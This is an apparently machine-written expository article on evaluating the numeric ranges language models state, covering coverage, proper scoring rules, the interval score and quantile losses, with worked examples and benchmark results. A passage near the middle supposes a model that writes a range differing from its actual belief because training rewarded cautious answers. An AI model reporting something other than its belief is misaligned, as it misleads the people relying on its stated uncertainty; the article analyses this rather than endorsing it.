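# Scoring the Numeric Ranges That Language Models State: Proper Scoring Rules, the Interval Score and CRPS

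## Asking a language model for a range

A scoring rule is a formula that assigns a forecast a number once the true value is known. Meteorologists and statisticians developed the theory for forecasts that include a measure of uncertainty, and researchers now apply it to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. A model can answer a question about an unknown quantity with a range and a probability, such as "90% sure it lies between 20 and 50". Two common rules for such answers are the interval score, which takes a range, and the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which takes a full probability distribution. Both are proper, which means roughly that forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe.

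### One question and three answers

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, assembled a benchmark named FermiEval from a thousand Fermi questions, such as how many pennies it would take to cover the state of Pennsylvania. American school contests use the name, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, for questions in which contestants make rough estimates to reach the right power of ten.

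The answer is easy to calculate from the state's land area, which the U.S. Census Bureau puts at 44,742.7 square miles, and a penny's diameter, which the U.S. Mint's *Penny FAQs* gives as 0.750 inches. A square grid would hold about 3.2 × 10¹⁴ pennies, or 320 trillion, and staggering the rows so that they fit closer together would add about 15% more. Under the rounding rule in NC Science Olympiad's *Fermi Questions* (2020), contestants would record 3.2 × 10¹⁴ as an exponent of 14. FermiEval's answer key has 10¹³, which looks like a mistake.

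A forecaster who has not done the sum could answer in three ways. The shortest answer is a single number, say 10¹⁴, which gives no hint of how far off it may be. A range with a chance attached, "90% sure it lies between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵", does give one. The fullest answer is a predictive distribution, which assigns probability to every possible value of the unknown quantity. Statisticians often write it as a cumulative distribution function F, where F(x) is the chance that the true value is x or less. An invented one for the pennies might run through these points:

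| Number of pennies, x | F(x), the chance that the true number is x or less |
|---|---|
| 10¹³ | 5% |
| 4 × 10¹³ | 25% |
| 10¹⁴ | 50% |
| 2.6 × 10¹⁴ | 75% |
| 10¹⁵ | 95% |

Reading the table from right to left, from a probability to a value, gives a quantile. The 5% quantile here is 10¹³, because 5% of the probability lies below it, and the 50% quantile, or median, is 10¹⁴. The true count falls near the 80% quantile, so this forecaster guessed somewhat low.

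The range from 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ comes from the same table. It runs from the 5% quantile to the 95% quantile, and it is called a central interval because it leaves a 5% chance on each side. Its nominal level, the chance it ought to have of containing the truth, is 90%. Statisticians write the nominal level as 1 − α, so α is 0.10 here, and the statistician Tilmann Gneiting treats a central interval as equivalent to a pair of quantile forecasts, at α/2 and 1 − α/2. It matters that the interval is central, because countless other ranges, such as zero to 6 × 10¹⁴, also hold 90% of this forecaster's probability, and a request for just "a 90% range" could mean any of them.

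Anyone who has the distribution can compute the central range at any level, but the two endpoints of a range are not enough to recover the distribution. They don't show whether the forecaster thinks the middle of the range is much more likely than its edges, or how far the remaining 5% of the probability extends beyond 10¹⁵.

### How the numbers come out of the model

Researchers get a range from a language model by asking for it in words. Epstein and colleagues wrote a prompt that allows the model to reason briefly but requires it to end with two whole numbers, L and U, in a fixed format that a program can read. The interval runs from 10 to the power L to 10 to the power U, at the level given in the prompt (90%, 95%, 99% or 99.8%). For the pennies, L = 13 and U = 15 would give the range above. The model cannot state a lower end of 3 × 10¹³, because L must be a whole number.

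Other researchers use other formats. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) collected forecasting questions from the news, such as the size of the silver supply deficit in 2025, and had models write a lower number, a median and an upper number between tags. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked about population statistics, such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. A program searched each reply for an estimate and two bounds and marked the reply invalid if it failed to find them. With only 2,000 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning allowed, the model DeepSeek-Reasoner often ran out before answering. In that run 88.8% of replies were invalid, so any coverage figure for it describes only about one question in nine.

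Models also give ranges unasked. When Qin and Andriushchenko had GPT-5.1 forecast the population of Montreal in 2027, it gave 4.76 million with a "plausible range" of about 4.52 to 4.96 million. It stated no probability for that range, so nobody can check whether such ranges contain the true value as often as they should. Naming a probability level in the prompt supplies the missing number, though how a model interprets the wording is a separate question.

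A weather centre, by contrast, starts with a distribution and derives the range from it. Its computers simulate the atmosphere many times from slightly different starting conditions, and the spread of the results approximates a predictive distribution. Thorarinsdottir describes these ensemble systems, and statistically corrected versions of them, as sources of probabilistic predictions. A forecaster who wants a 90% range can take the 5% and 95% quantiles of that distribution. A language model gives the two numbers first, and any distribution behind them is conjecture. Vandeventer, Imrem and Wild (2026), who promote a rival kind of model, rightly point out in *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* that a model's answer about its own confidence is just more text.

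A language model draws each token from a distribution over possible next tokens, so its answers to a repeated numeric question vary and form a distribution over numbers. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (2026) describes how to estimate several quantiles of that distribution from the model's internal activity, without sampling answers one by one. The range a model writes may not match those quantiles. The spread of sampled answers is also not the same as uncertainty about the world. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026) point out in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* that the spread comes from random choices in generating text, and that equating it with the model's uncertainty requires an explicit assumption.

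### What "90%" means when the answer is fixed

Statistics has three names for ranges like these, and papers on language models use all of them. A 95% confidence interval is computed from a sample by a procedure that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated samples, so the 95% describes the procedure. A 95% credible interval is a range that someone, given what they know, thinks has a 95% probability of containing an unknown quantity. A prediction interval is a range for a future observation, such as tomorrow's highest temperature.

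The pennies example involves no sample and no future event. The number is fixed and only the forecaster's knowledge of it is uncertain, so the range is best understood as a credible interval. Epstein and colleagues ask the models for a "confidence interval" but explain in an appendix that they mean a credible interval. Hobor and colleagues also write "confidence interval" in a sample prompt and "credible interval" in their analysis. Qin and Andriushchenko use the term prediction intervals, which suits questions about future events.

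The check on the ranges is the same under any of the names. One range either contains the truth or misses it, so a single question cannot test a claim of 90%. Over N questions, with ranges from lᵢ to uᵢ and true values yᵢ, coverage is the share on which the truth fell inside:

coverage = (number of questions with lᵢ ≤ yᵢ ≤ uᵢ) / N

A model is calibrated at the 90% level if its 90% ranges contain the truth on about 90 of every 100 questions. Because of chance, a perfectly calibrated model would usually score between 84 and 96 on 100 unrelated questions. Coverage also depends on which questions the researchers chose, since a model can reach 90% overall by covering nearly every easy question and far too few of the hard ones. Errors in the answer key affect coverage too. For example, the range "10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵" contains the true number of pennies, but FermiEval would count it as a miss because its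 answer key is wrong.

One wrong key cannot explain the shortfalls in coverage that researchers have measured. Epstein and colleagues tested small and by now old models, such as GPT-4o-mini, and found that their 99% ranges covered the truth about 65% of the time. Hobor and colleagues found coverage between 9% and 44% for 95% ranges from eleven models. The best of the eleven models in *QuantSightBench*, Gemini 3.1 Pro, reached 79.1% against a target of 90%. The three groups asked about different things at different levels, so the figures do not form a trend, but all of them are below target.

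### Three ways for a range to be bad

A low coverage figure does not identify the cause. A range can be bad because the model has little information about the quantity, because its internal estimate of its uncertainty is wrong, or because the range it writes does not match that estimate.

Lack of knowledge is easiest to see in a forecaster with no other fault. *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness* (Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery, 2007) gives an example in which each day's outcome comes from a bell curve with mean μ and variance 1, and μ itself is drawn each day from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. An ideal forecaster sees μ and issues exactly the first curve, so its 90% interval is 3.29 units wide. A "climatological" forecaster knows only the long-run record and issues the same curve every day, with mean 0 and variance 2, so its interval is 4.65 units wide. Both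 forecasters' intervals contain the outcome on 90% of days, and over 10,000 simulated days a standard check of calibration did not distinguish between them. The climatological forecaster's interval is wider only because it knows less. Statisticians call narrowness sharpness, and Gneiting and colleagues set the goal of forecasting as the greatest sharpness that calibration allows. A language model that knows almost nothing about the size of Pennsylvania might therefore be right to give a range as wide as "10⁹ to 10¹⁷".

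Misjudgement is a mismatch between the range and the model's knowledge. It is usually overprecision, where intervals are too narrow for their nominal level. For example, a model with only a vague notion of the state's area writes "1.0 to 1.2 × 10¹⁴" and attaches 90% to it. Ignorance and overprecision tend to occur together, and a miss alone doesn't show which caused it. *CausalDS* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents estimate cause and effect from data, reports coverage below 95% for every model's 95% intervals and sorts the misses into intervals that were too narrow and intervals centred in the wrong place. Hobor and colleagues found the second problem on questions from an American health survey, where the models' median estimate was 18.0% and the median true figure was 40.3%. Wider ranges would have contained more of the true values, but the estimates would have been just as far off.

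The remaining possibility is that the model states a range that differs from what it believes. Allan Murphy, a pioneer in the study of forecast quality, covered this kind of mismatch in a 1993 essay on what makes a forecast good. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification* summarises his three criteria: consistency is agreement with the forecaster's own best judgement, quality is agreement with what happened, and value is the benefit to someone making a decision. A range that differs from the model's belief fails the consistency criterion, however well it matches events. Outsiders can seldom check consistency, even when the forecaster is a person. Brooks and Doswell (1996) examined 590 temperature forecasts for Oklahoma City in *A Comparison of Measures-Oriented and Distributions-Oriented Approaches to Forecast Verification*, but did not assess consistency because they had no access to the forecasters'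 judgements.

A further difficulty is that a language model may have no settled judgement to consult. Matta and colleagues define a model's belief as a probability over possible states of the world, add that nobody can read it off the model's weights, and do not assume that a real model has a coherent one. There is some evidence that models' reports differ from their beliefs. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested a model on scenarios in which it should have been uncertain. The model expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, in 27% when it could abstain, and in 80% when it had to give its confidence as a number. Reports that differ so much with the format can hardly all match one underlying belief. The experiment used confidence ratings rather than ranges, so it does not measure how far a written range strays from belief, but it is a good reason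 not to assume that the numbers a model states express what it believes.

A hospital that plans its beds around the upper end of a forecast will run short if that end is too low, and Qin and Andriushchenko warn that poorly calibrated uncertainty can misinform decisions without anyone noticing. The remedy depends on the cause. Recalibration can reduce overprecision by correcting the intervals with a rule learnt from questions with known answers. Hobor and colleagues learnt such a rule from 30% of the replies, applied it to the rest, and brought coverage close to 95% in most cases. If the model lacks knowledge, the remedy is to give it more information, but the results so far are mixed. Access to a news archive improved the forecasts in *QuantSightBench*, especially for models with downloadable weights, but in a small trial by Hobor and colleagues, web search raised Claude Sonnet's median error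 by 140% and Gemini Pro's by 77%.

A gap between belief and report is harder to repair. Recalibration can hide the gap as long as it stays the same from one set of questions to the next, but it may not stay the same if the model shades its answers only in some situations. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) recommends proper scoring rules because they encourage a forecaster to be careful and honest. They do this only if the forecaster is trying to score well, and the score compares the report with the truth, not with the belief. Suppose a model believes that the number of pennies is between 1.0 and 1.2 × 10¹⁴, but writes "10¹³ to 10¹⁵" because its training rewarded cautious answers. The range it writes is dishonest but contains the true number, which the honest range would have missed.

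## Proper and strictly proper scoring rules

*Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) introduces the subject as a game between a forecaster and Nature. The forecaster states a probability distribution P for an unknown quantity, Nature reveals the value y, and the forecaster receives a penalty S(P, y), where S is the scoring rule.

Suppose the forecaster actually believes a distribution Q, which may or may not be the P it reports. Before Nature reveals anything, the forecaster can work out the penalty to expect, by weighting each possible value by its probability under Q:

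S(P, Q) = the average of S(P, Y) when Y follows Q

A scoring rule is proper if no report has a lower expected penalty than the belief itself:

S(Q, Q) ≤ S(P, Q) for every P and Q

A proper scoring rule is strictly proper if the two sides of the inequality are equal only when P = Q. A forecaster then gets the best expected score only by reporting their true belief, whereas under a rule that is merely proper, some other reports may tie with it.

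These scores are losses, so lower is better. Gneiting and Raftery treat scores as rewards, so their inequality is reversed and their formulas for the interval score and the CRPS begin with a minus sign. In their convention, a loss of 0.09 becomes a score of −0.09, and higher is better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) write in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* that most of the newer literature uses losses. Some authors, including Dawid and Musio, also put the outcome before the forecast in their notation.

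The idea came from weather forecasting. Meteorologists had argued for more than half a century about how to grade forecasts when Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a squared penalty for stated probabilities. I. J. Good added the logarithmic score in 1952. John McCarthy gave the first clear statement of propriety in 1956, and Robert Winkler and Allan Murphy apparently coined the word "proper" in 1968. Leonard Savage used proper scores as a foundation for the theory of subjective probability in 1971. James Matheson and Winkler extended them to continuous quantities in 1976, which led to the CRPS.

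### A yes-or-no example

Take a forecaster who believes there is a 70% chance of rain tomorrow and has to state a probability p. Rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0. An obvious penalty is the absolute error, which is 1 − p if it rains and p if it stays dry. The forecaster expects to lose

0.7(1 − p) + 0.3p = 0.7 − 0.4p

The expected loss falls steadily as p rises, so the best report is 1, with an expected loss of 0.30 against 0.42 for the honest answer of 0.7. Brehmer and Gneiting (2018), in *Properization*, give the general result that the best report is 1 for any belief above one half and 0 for any belief below it.

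Squaring the error removes the incentive to misreport. The expected loss becomes 0.7(1 − p)² + 0.3p², which is smallest at p = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. The squared error is called the Brier score. The table compares both penalties with two other common ones. The zero-one loss is 0 if the outcome the forecaster called more likely happens and 1 otherwise. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

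| Stated chance of rain | Absolute error | Squared error (Brier) | Zero-one loss | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0.795 |
| 0.6 | 0.46 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.632 |
| 0.7 (the belief) | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.611 |
| 0.9 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.765 |
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | infinite |

*Expected losses for a forecaster who believes the chance of rain is 0.7.*

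The Brier and logarithmic scores are strictly proper, and absolute error is improper. The zero-one loss, whose average is the misclassification rate in machine learning, is proper but not strictly so, because a forecaster whose honest probability is above one half gets the same score for any report above one half. Brehmer and Gneiting derive it from absolute error by a method that makes most improper rules proper. The scorer replaces each report with the one that would be best under the original penalty if the forecaster believed the stated probability, then applies that penalty. Under absolute error, a stated 0.7 becomes a 1 before scoring, so the forecaster gains nothing by exaggerating.

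Penalties for numeric forecasts can go wrong in the same way. Suppose a forecaster states a mean μ and a variance σ². An early rule added the variance to the squared error, giving (y − μ)² + σ². Lindgren (2026), in *Proper scoring rules for prediction assessment*, shows that the expected loss is smallest at σ = 0, so the rule favours people who claim to have no uncertainty. Dividing by the variance instead, as in (y − μ)²/σ², has the opposite fault, because a forecaster can push the expected loss towards zero by stating an ever larger variance. Thorarinsdottir (2021), in *Forecast evaluation II*, uses this rule as an exercise in hedging. Adding the logarithm of σ² to this second penalty makes it proper.

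Gneiting and Raftery used real data to show how badly an improper rule can mislead. They took 16,015 two-day forecasts of air pressure over the Pacific Northwest, each based on five computer simulations. They expressed each forecast as a bell curve centred on the average of the five, with a standard deviation r times the spread of the simulations, and looked for the r with the best average score. The simulations were too close together, since the typical error was 1.55 times the typical spread, so a sensible r is well above 1. The best r was between 1.62 and 2.41 under four proper scores, but 0.05 and 0.02 under two improper scores, one of which meteorologists had used to assess such forecasts. An r that close to zero gives forecasts with almost no uncertainty.

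### Uncertainty and divergence

A little algebra turns the expected Brier score in the rain example into 0.21 + (p − 0.7)². The first part does not depend on the report, and the second is zero only for the honest one. Every proper score splits in this way:

S(P, Q) = H(Q) + d(P, Q)

The entropy H(Q) = S(Q, Q) is the expected loss of an honest report, and it measures how uncertain Q is. The divergence d(P, Q) is the extra expected loss from reporting P instead of Q. A scoring rule is proper exactly when the divergence is never negative, and strictly proper when it is also zero only for P = Q.

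For a yes-or-no event with probability q and a stated probability p, the Brier score has an entropy of q(1 − q) and a divergence of (p − q)². For the logarithmic score, the entropy is Shannon entropy and the divergence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. In the table, stating 0.9 instead of 0.7 adds 0.04 to the expected Brier score and about 0.154 to the expected logarithmic score.

Q can also stand for the distribution that the outcomes really follow, and the split then describes the average loss over many forecasts. If it rains on half of all days and nobody can tell which, even a perfect forecaster has an average Brier score of 0.25. In a desert where it rains on one day in a hundred, a forecaster who always says 1% averages 0.0099. The second forecaster scores better because the weather is easier to predict. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery allow direct comparisons only between forecasts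 of the same set of events.

The true distribution is hard to define for a fixed quantity such as the number of pennies that would cover Pennsylvania. Strictly speaking, it puts all its probability on one value. A forecaster who gives a 50% chance that the number exceeds 10¹⁴ has a Brier score of 0.25, all of it divergence, even if 50% was a reasonable answer for someone who had not done the calculation. Lindgren suggests reading the "true" distribution as properly calibrated uncertainty given the available observations. This keeps the split meaningful, but it requires deciding which information counts as available, which is hard when the forecaster is a language model trained on much of the internet.

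### The convexity theorem

Gneiting and Raftery proved a theorem that describes all proper scoring rules at once, extending earlier results by McCarthy and Savage. For rewards it involves convex functions, which curve upwards like a bowl. For losses the bowl turns over and the functions are concave. A loss is proper exactly when its expected values are the tangents to some concave function H, and strictly proper exactly when H is strictly concave, with no straight stretches. For a yes-or-no event, with a stated probability p and a belief q, the formula is

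S(p, q) = H(p) + (q − p) H′(p)

where H′(p) is the slope of H at p.

For a fixed report, the expected loss is q times the loss if it rains plus (1 − q) times the loss if it stays dry, where q is the forecaster's believed probability of rain. Its graph against q is therefore a straight line, and each possible report has its own line. At each belief, the best report is the one with the lowest line, and these lowest points form a concave curve. Under a proper rule, the line for report p touches this curve at q = p and never goes below it, so it must be a tangent to the curve at that point.

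Conversely, any concave curve defines a proper scoring rule if the tangent at p gives the expected loss of reporting p for each belief q. Tangents to a concave curve never pass below it, so at belief q no tangent is lower than the one that touches the curve there, and reporting q minimizes expected loss. For the Brier score, the curve is q(1 − q), and the tangent at 0.7 touches it at a height of 0.21 with a slope of −0.4. That tangent equals 0.09 at q = 1 and 0.49 at q = 0, which are the squared errors of a 0.7 forecast on a wet day and a dry day.

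For the zero-one loss, the curve rises in a straight line to a peak at 0.5, then falls in a straight line. All reports above 0.5 have the falling line as their tangent, so they receive the same score.

A concave honest expected loss does not by itself make a scoring rule proper. Under absolute error, the honest expected loss is 2q(1 − q), which has the same shape as the curve for the Brier score, as Brehmer and Gneiting note. But at q = 0.7, the line for a report of 0.7 has a slope of −0.4 and the curve has a slope of −0.8, so the line crosses the curve instead of touching it.

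The same reasoning works for distributions over numbers, because the expected loss of a fixed report is still linear in the belief. The theorem needs only a technical condition, mainly that honest reports have finite expected losses. Any concave function yields a proper score, so there are infinitely many of them.

*The theory of proper scoring rules*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software library, gives a way to compare scores for yes-or-no events. Suppose each person takes an umbrella if the stated chance of rain exceeds some personal cutoff. Apart from technicalities, every proper score for a yes-or-no event is a weighted sum of the losses these people suffer from bad decisions. The Brier score weights all cutoffs equally, while the logarithmic score gives far more weight to cutoffs near 0 and 1, so its penalty for a wrong forecast grows without limit as the forecaster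 approaches certainty.

### Scoring a number or a range

People often want less than a full distribution from a forecaster. Dawid and Musio show that the loss function for almost any decision problem can be turned into a proper scoring rule. The rule scores a reported distribution P by the loss from the action that minimizes expected loss under P. Under Q, no action has a lower expected loss than the one chosen for Q, so someone who believes Q can do no better than to report Q.

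Here the action is to state a number. The mean of the forecaster's distribution minimizes expected squared error, and the median minimizes expected absolute error. This explains the odd result in the rain example. If rain counts as 1 and no rain as 0, a forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance has a median of 1, and so minimizes expected absolute error by stating 1 instead of the probability, 0.7.

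Forecasters therefore need to know which summary they will be scored on. Surveys cited by Gneiting (2011), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, show that businesses widely use squared error, absolute error and absolute percentage error. The best forecast is not the same under all three. Lindgren points out that many researchers apply absolute error to forecast means, so even a perfect model may not get the best score. Thorarinsdottir notes that no suitable loss exists for some summaries, including the variance and the mode (the most likely value).

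Quantiles do have one. For the quantile at level τ, a stated value r and a true value y, the usual loss is

τ(y − r) if y is above r, and (1 − τ)(r − y) if y is below r

At the 5% level, the penalty is 0.05 for each unit the truth is above r and 0.95 for each unit it is below. Raising r slightly therefore increases the penalty by 0.95 per unit if the truth is below r and reduces it by 0.05 per unit if the truth is above. The expected increase and decrease are equal when the forecaster thinks there is a 5% chance that the truth is below r, so the best answer is the forecaster's 5% quantile.

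The interval score for a central 90% interval is the sum of the losses for the 5% and 95% quantiles, multiplied by a constant. As a score for distributions, it is proper but not strictly proper, because different distributions that share both quantiles receive the same score whatever the true value is.

If the forecaster's distribution has only one 5% quantile and one 95% quantile, reporting that pair as the endpoints is the only way to minimize the expected loss. Waghmare and Ziegel call such a loss strictly consistent for that pair of quantiles. The forecaster therefore has a reason to report both ends of the range honestly.

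### Incentive and evaluation

Scoring rules are used to encourage honest forecasts, which Gneiting and Raftery call elicitation, and to evaluate forecasts by grading or ranking them once the outcome is known. The same formula can serve both purposes, but the assumptions behind them differ.

A proper score encourages honest reports from a forecaster who has a belief, knows the rule and wants a low expected loss. Honest reports minimize the loss that the forecaster expects under its own belief, even if that belief is badly wrong. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance of rain is 70%, but it rains on only half of such days. It expects an average Brier score of 0.21 from honest reports and will get 0.29. Reporting 60% would have given it 0.26, but nothing it believed gave it a reason to do so. An honest report also doesn't get the better score every time. On a wet day, a forecaster who said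 100% beats one who said 70%, with a score of 0 against 0.09. If the 70% is right, this happens on seven days out of ten, but the forecaster who said 100% still does worse overall because it scores 1 on a dry day instead of 0.49.

Evaluating forecasters with a proper score requires no assumption about their motives. The scorer averages each forecaster's losses and prefers the one with the lower average. Propriety guarantees that, in the long run, no forecaster has a lower average loss than one who reports the true distribution. Waghmare and Ziegel stress, however, that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently even with unlimited data. Suppose an event has a 10% chance, and one forecaster always says 1% while another always says 25%. The first does better on the Brier score, with a divergence of 0.0081 against 0.0225, but worse on the logarithmic score, with about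 0.14 against 0.07, because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes the 1% forecast each time the event occurs.

An average of proper scores is also proper, as Lindgren shows, but other scores computed from proper scores may not be. Meteorologists often report a skill score, which is a forecaster's improvement over a simple reference, such as the historical average, divided by the greatest possible improvement. Gneiting and Raftery warn that skill scores are generally improper even when they are based on a proper score. Murphy showed in 1973 that, for skill scores based on the Brier score, the advantage of hedging becomes negligible as the number of independent forecasts grows.

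## The interval score and its trade between width and coverage

A forecaster asked for 90% ranges can reach exactly 90% coverage without knowing anything about the questions. It can answer "between minus infinity and infinity" on nine questions out of ten, which always contains the true value, and give a single number that is sure to be wrong on the tenth. Qin and Andriushchenko make a similar point about a model that always gives the infinite range, which achieves perfect coverage with useless answers.

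Scoring average width as well as coverage rules out infinite ranges, but the trick also works with finite ones. A wind farm's output, for example, always lies between zero and the farm's capacity. Several papers on wind power, electricity demand and electricity prices had graded interval forecasts with the coverage width-based criterion, which takes the average width of the intervals and increases it steeply if coverage over the whole batch falls short of the target. Pinson and Tastu (2014), in *Discussion of "Prediction intervals for short-term wind farm generation forecasts"*, showed how to game this criterion.

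Pinson and Tastu's example is a quantity between 0 and 1 that usually falls near one end or the other. The correct central 90% interval runs from 0.017 to 0.983 and scores 0.966, its width. A rival forecaster ignores the quantity and randomly answers "0 to 1" 90% of the time and "exactly 0.5" the other 10%. Its coverage is also 90%, but its average width is only 0.90, so it gets the better score. They concluded that the results of the papers that had relied on the criterion were hard to judge.

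### A fixed fine for a miss

The criterion fails partly because it judges a whole batch of answers at once, so a forecaster can make up for bad answers to some questions with needlessly wide answers to others. An obvious fix is to score each question separately, with a penalty equal to the width of the range plus a fixed amount if the range misses the true value.

Suppose the fine is 20 and the forecaster's belief is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10. The honest 90% interval is 32.9 units wide and has a 10% chance of incurring the fine, so its expected loss is 32.9 + 2 = 34.9. A single number has no width and is practically certain to miss, so its expected loss is 20, and no range has a lower expected loss.

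This is because widening a range slightly adds the extra width to the forecaster's loss, but avoids the penalty if the truth lies in the added strip. With a penalty of 20, widening lowers the expected loss only where the forecaster's probability density, the probability per unit of length, is above 1/20, or 0.05. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 has a peak density of only 0.04, so covering any part of it raises the expected loss. The table gives the best range for other beliefs.

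| Standard deviation of the belief | Width of the best range | Chance that it contains the truth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.1 | 96% |
| 2 | 6.7 | 90% |
| 4 | 9.4 | 76% |
| 6 | 9.1 | 55% |
| 10 | 0 | 0% |

*Best reports under a loss of width plus a fine of 20 for a miss.*

A fine of 20 makes a 90% range the best one to state only when the forecaster's standard deviation is about 2. As the standard deviation rises from there, the best range at first widens too slowly and then shrinks. Above a standard deviation of about 8 it collapses to a point, so the rule rewards false precision when the forecaster is most uncertain.

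Statisticians call this Casella's paradox. *A Paradox in Decision-Theoretic Interval Estimation* (Casella, Hwang and Robert, 1993) studied it for the standard interval for an average and suggested replacing the loss. *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* (Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues, 2018) discusses one replacement, in which the penalty for width is width/(width + λ) for some constant λ. This penalty stays below 1 however wide the range is, so a forecaster always has reason to give a range some width. But the coverage of the best range still depends on λ and on the shape of the distribution, and choosing a λ that gives 90% coverage would require knowing the distribution in advance.

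Kabaila (2012), in *Note on a paradox in decision-theoretic interval estimation*, showed that dividing the width by the true standard deviation of the data also removes the paradox in the standard case. He did not recommend the method for general use, because he considered width and coverage too different to add together. He preferred to look for the narrowest intervals among those whose coverage never drops below the target. Neither approach helps much in grading a language model's answer about pennies in Pennsylvania, because there is no known standard deviation and no procedure with guaranteed coverage.

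### Building the score from two quantile losses

The interval score penalizes a miss in proportion to its size. It is the sum of the quantile losses, also called pinball losses, for the two ends of the interval, l at level α/2 and u at level 1 − α/2. The loss at level τ is the distance between the truth and the stated quantile, multiplied by τ if the truth is above the quantile and by 1 − τ if it is below.

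If the truth y lies inside the interval, it is above l and below u, and the two losses add up to

(α/2)(y − l) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l)

The truth cancels out and only the width remains. If y is below l, the sum is

(1 − α/2)(l − y) + (α/2)(u − y) = (α/2)(u − l) + (l − y)

which is the same charge for width plus the distance of the miss. A miss above u works the same way. Multiplying everything by 2/α makes a unit of width cost 1 and gives the interval score:

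interval score = (u − l) + (2/α) × (distance from y to the interval)

The distance is zero if the interval contains y. Gneiting and Raftery trace the formula to Dunsmore in 1968 and Winkler in 1972, and many papers call it the Winkler score.

To find the best report, suppose the forecaster's belief has a density f and a cumulative distribution function F. The expected score is

(u − l) + (2/α) ∫ (l − y) f(y) dy + (2/α) ∫ (y − u) f(y) dy

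where the first integral covers values below l and the second covers values above u. Raising l slightly makes the interval narrower and increases the distance of every miss below it. The derivatives are

with respect to l: −1 + (2/α) F(l)

with respect to u: 1 − (2/α) (1 − F(u))

Moving an endpoint also changes which values count as misses, but this adds nothing to the derivatives, because a value exactly at the endpoint misses by a distance of zero. Setting both derivatives to zero gives F(l) = α/2 and F(u) = 1 − α/2. Each derivative increases with its endpoint, so this solution is a minimum. At α = 0.1, the best endpoints are therefore the 5% and 95% quantiles. The argument requires the belief to have a finite mean, since otherwise the expected distance of a miss could be infinite.

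When α = 1, both conditions become F = 0.5 and the interval shrinks to the median, which is the best report under absolute error. Lindgren proves this case by differentiating in the same way.

Other scores for a central interval are also proper. The scorer could weight the two quantile losses differently, or first apply an increasing function to the endpoints and the truth. Brehmer and Gneiting (2020), in *Scoring Interval Forecasts*, proved that the interval score is essentially the only proper score that meets two natural requirements. The score must not change when someone adds the same amount to the endpoints and the truth, and it must treat misses above and below alike. For the shortest interval with 90% probability, which may not be central, they found that for many realistic classes of distributions, no loss function rewards honest reports.

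The interval score also penalizes the tricks described above. A forecaster who gives even one infinite range has an infinite average loss. In Pinson and Tastu's example, the correct interval has an expected score of 0.98 and the random mixture 1.65, because "exactly 0.5" is far from the values that usually occur. Gneiting and Raftery mention that two meteorologists, Hamill and Wilks, used an equivalent score for 50% intervals in 1995 and saw no obvious way of gaming it, which the derivation explains.

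### The price of a miss

The multiplier 2/α sets how heavily the score penalizes missed distance relative to width. An outcome one unit outside a 90% interval adds as much to the score as 20 units of width. At 95% it adds as much as 40 units, and at 99% as much as 200.

Suppose a model gives the range 20 to 50 at the 90% level. If the truth is 35, the score is 30, the width of the range. If the truth is 52, the score is 30 + 20 × 2 = 70. A range of 15 to 55 would have scored 40 in both cases. If the model had stated its original range at the 99% level, the miss would have added 400, for a score of 430.

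The penalty rate determines how far a forecaster should widen a range. Moving an end outwards improves the expected score as long as the chance that the true value lies beyond it is more than α/2, which is 1 in 20 at the 90% level and 1 in 200 at the 99% level.

Brehmer and Gneiting give an example in which wider and narrower intervals have the same expected score. A count can be 0, 1, 2 or 3, with probabilities of 10%, 40%, 40% and 10%. The forecaster must give an 80% interval, so the penalty is 10 for each unit by which the interval misses the count. The interval from 1 to 2 has a width of 1 and an expected penalty of 2. Extending it to 0 adds 1 to the width and removes 1 from the expected penalty, as does extending it to 3. The intervals 1–2, 0–2, 1–3 and 0–3 therefore all have an expected score of 3, although their coverage is 80%, 90%, 90% and 100%. Ties like these can arise when the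 answers are whole numbers, so honestly reported ranges for small counts may contain the truth more often than their nominal level suggests.

*FinBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI agents forecast financial returns, uses the interval score for 80% intervals. It describes wide intervals as "cowardice" and narrow ones that miss as "recklessness". The "cowardice" label is a little unfair, since a forecaster who knows little about tomorrow's return ought to give a wide interval.

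The interval score has the same units as the quantity being estimated, so when scores are averaged, a question about trillions of pennies would dominate one about percentages. Qin and Andriushchenko, and Epstein and colleagues, therefore apply the score to the logarithms of the quantities.

### A bell curve with a known spread

The trade is easiest to see for a forecaster whose belief is correct. Let the truth follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and let the forecaster report the range that extends h on each side of the centre. With k = h/σ, the expected interval score is

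2h + (4σ/α) [φ(k) − k(1 − Φ(k))]

where φ is the density of the standard bell curve and Φ is its cumulative distribution function. The first term is the width. The second is the expected penalty, with equal contributions from misses on each side. For σ = 1 and a nominal level of 90%, the formula gives these values:

| Half-width, h | Coverage | Width | Expected penalty | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
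| 0 | 0% | 0 | 15.96 | 15.96 |
| 0.82 | 59% | 1.64 | 4.62 | 6.27 |
| 1 | 68% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| 1.645 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 2.5 | 98.8% | 5.00 | 0.08 | 5.08 |
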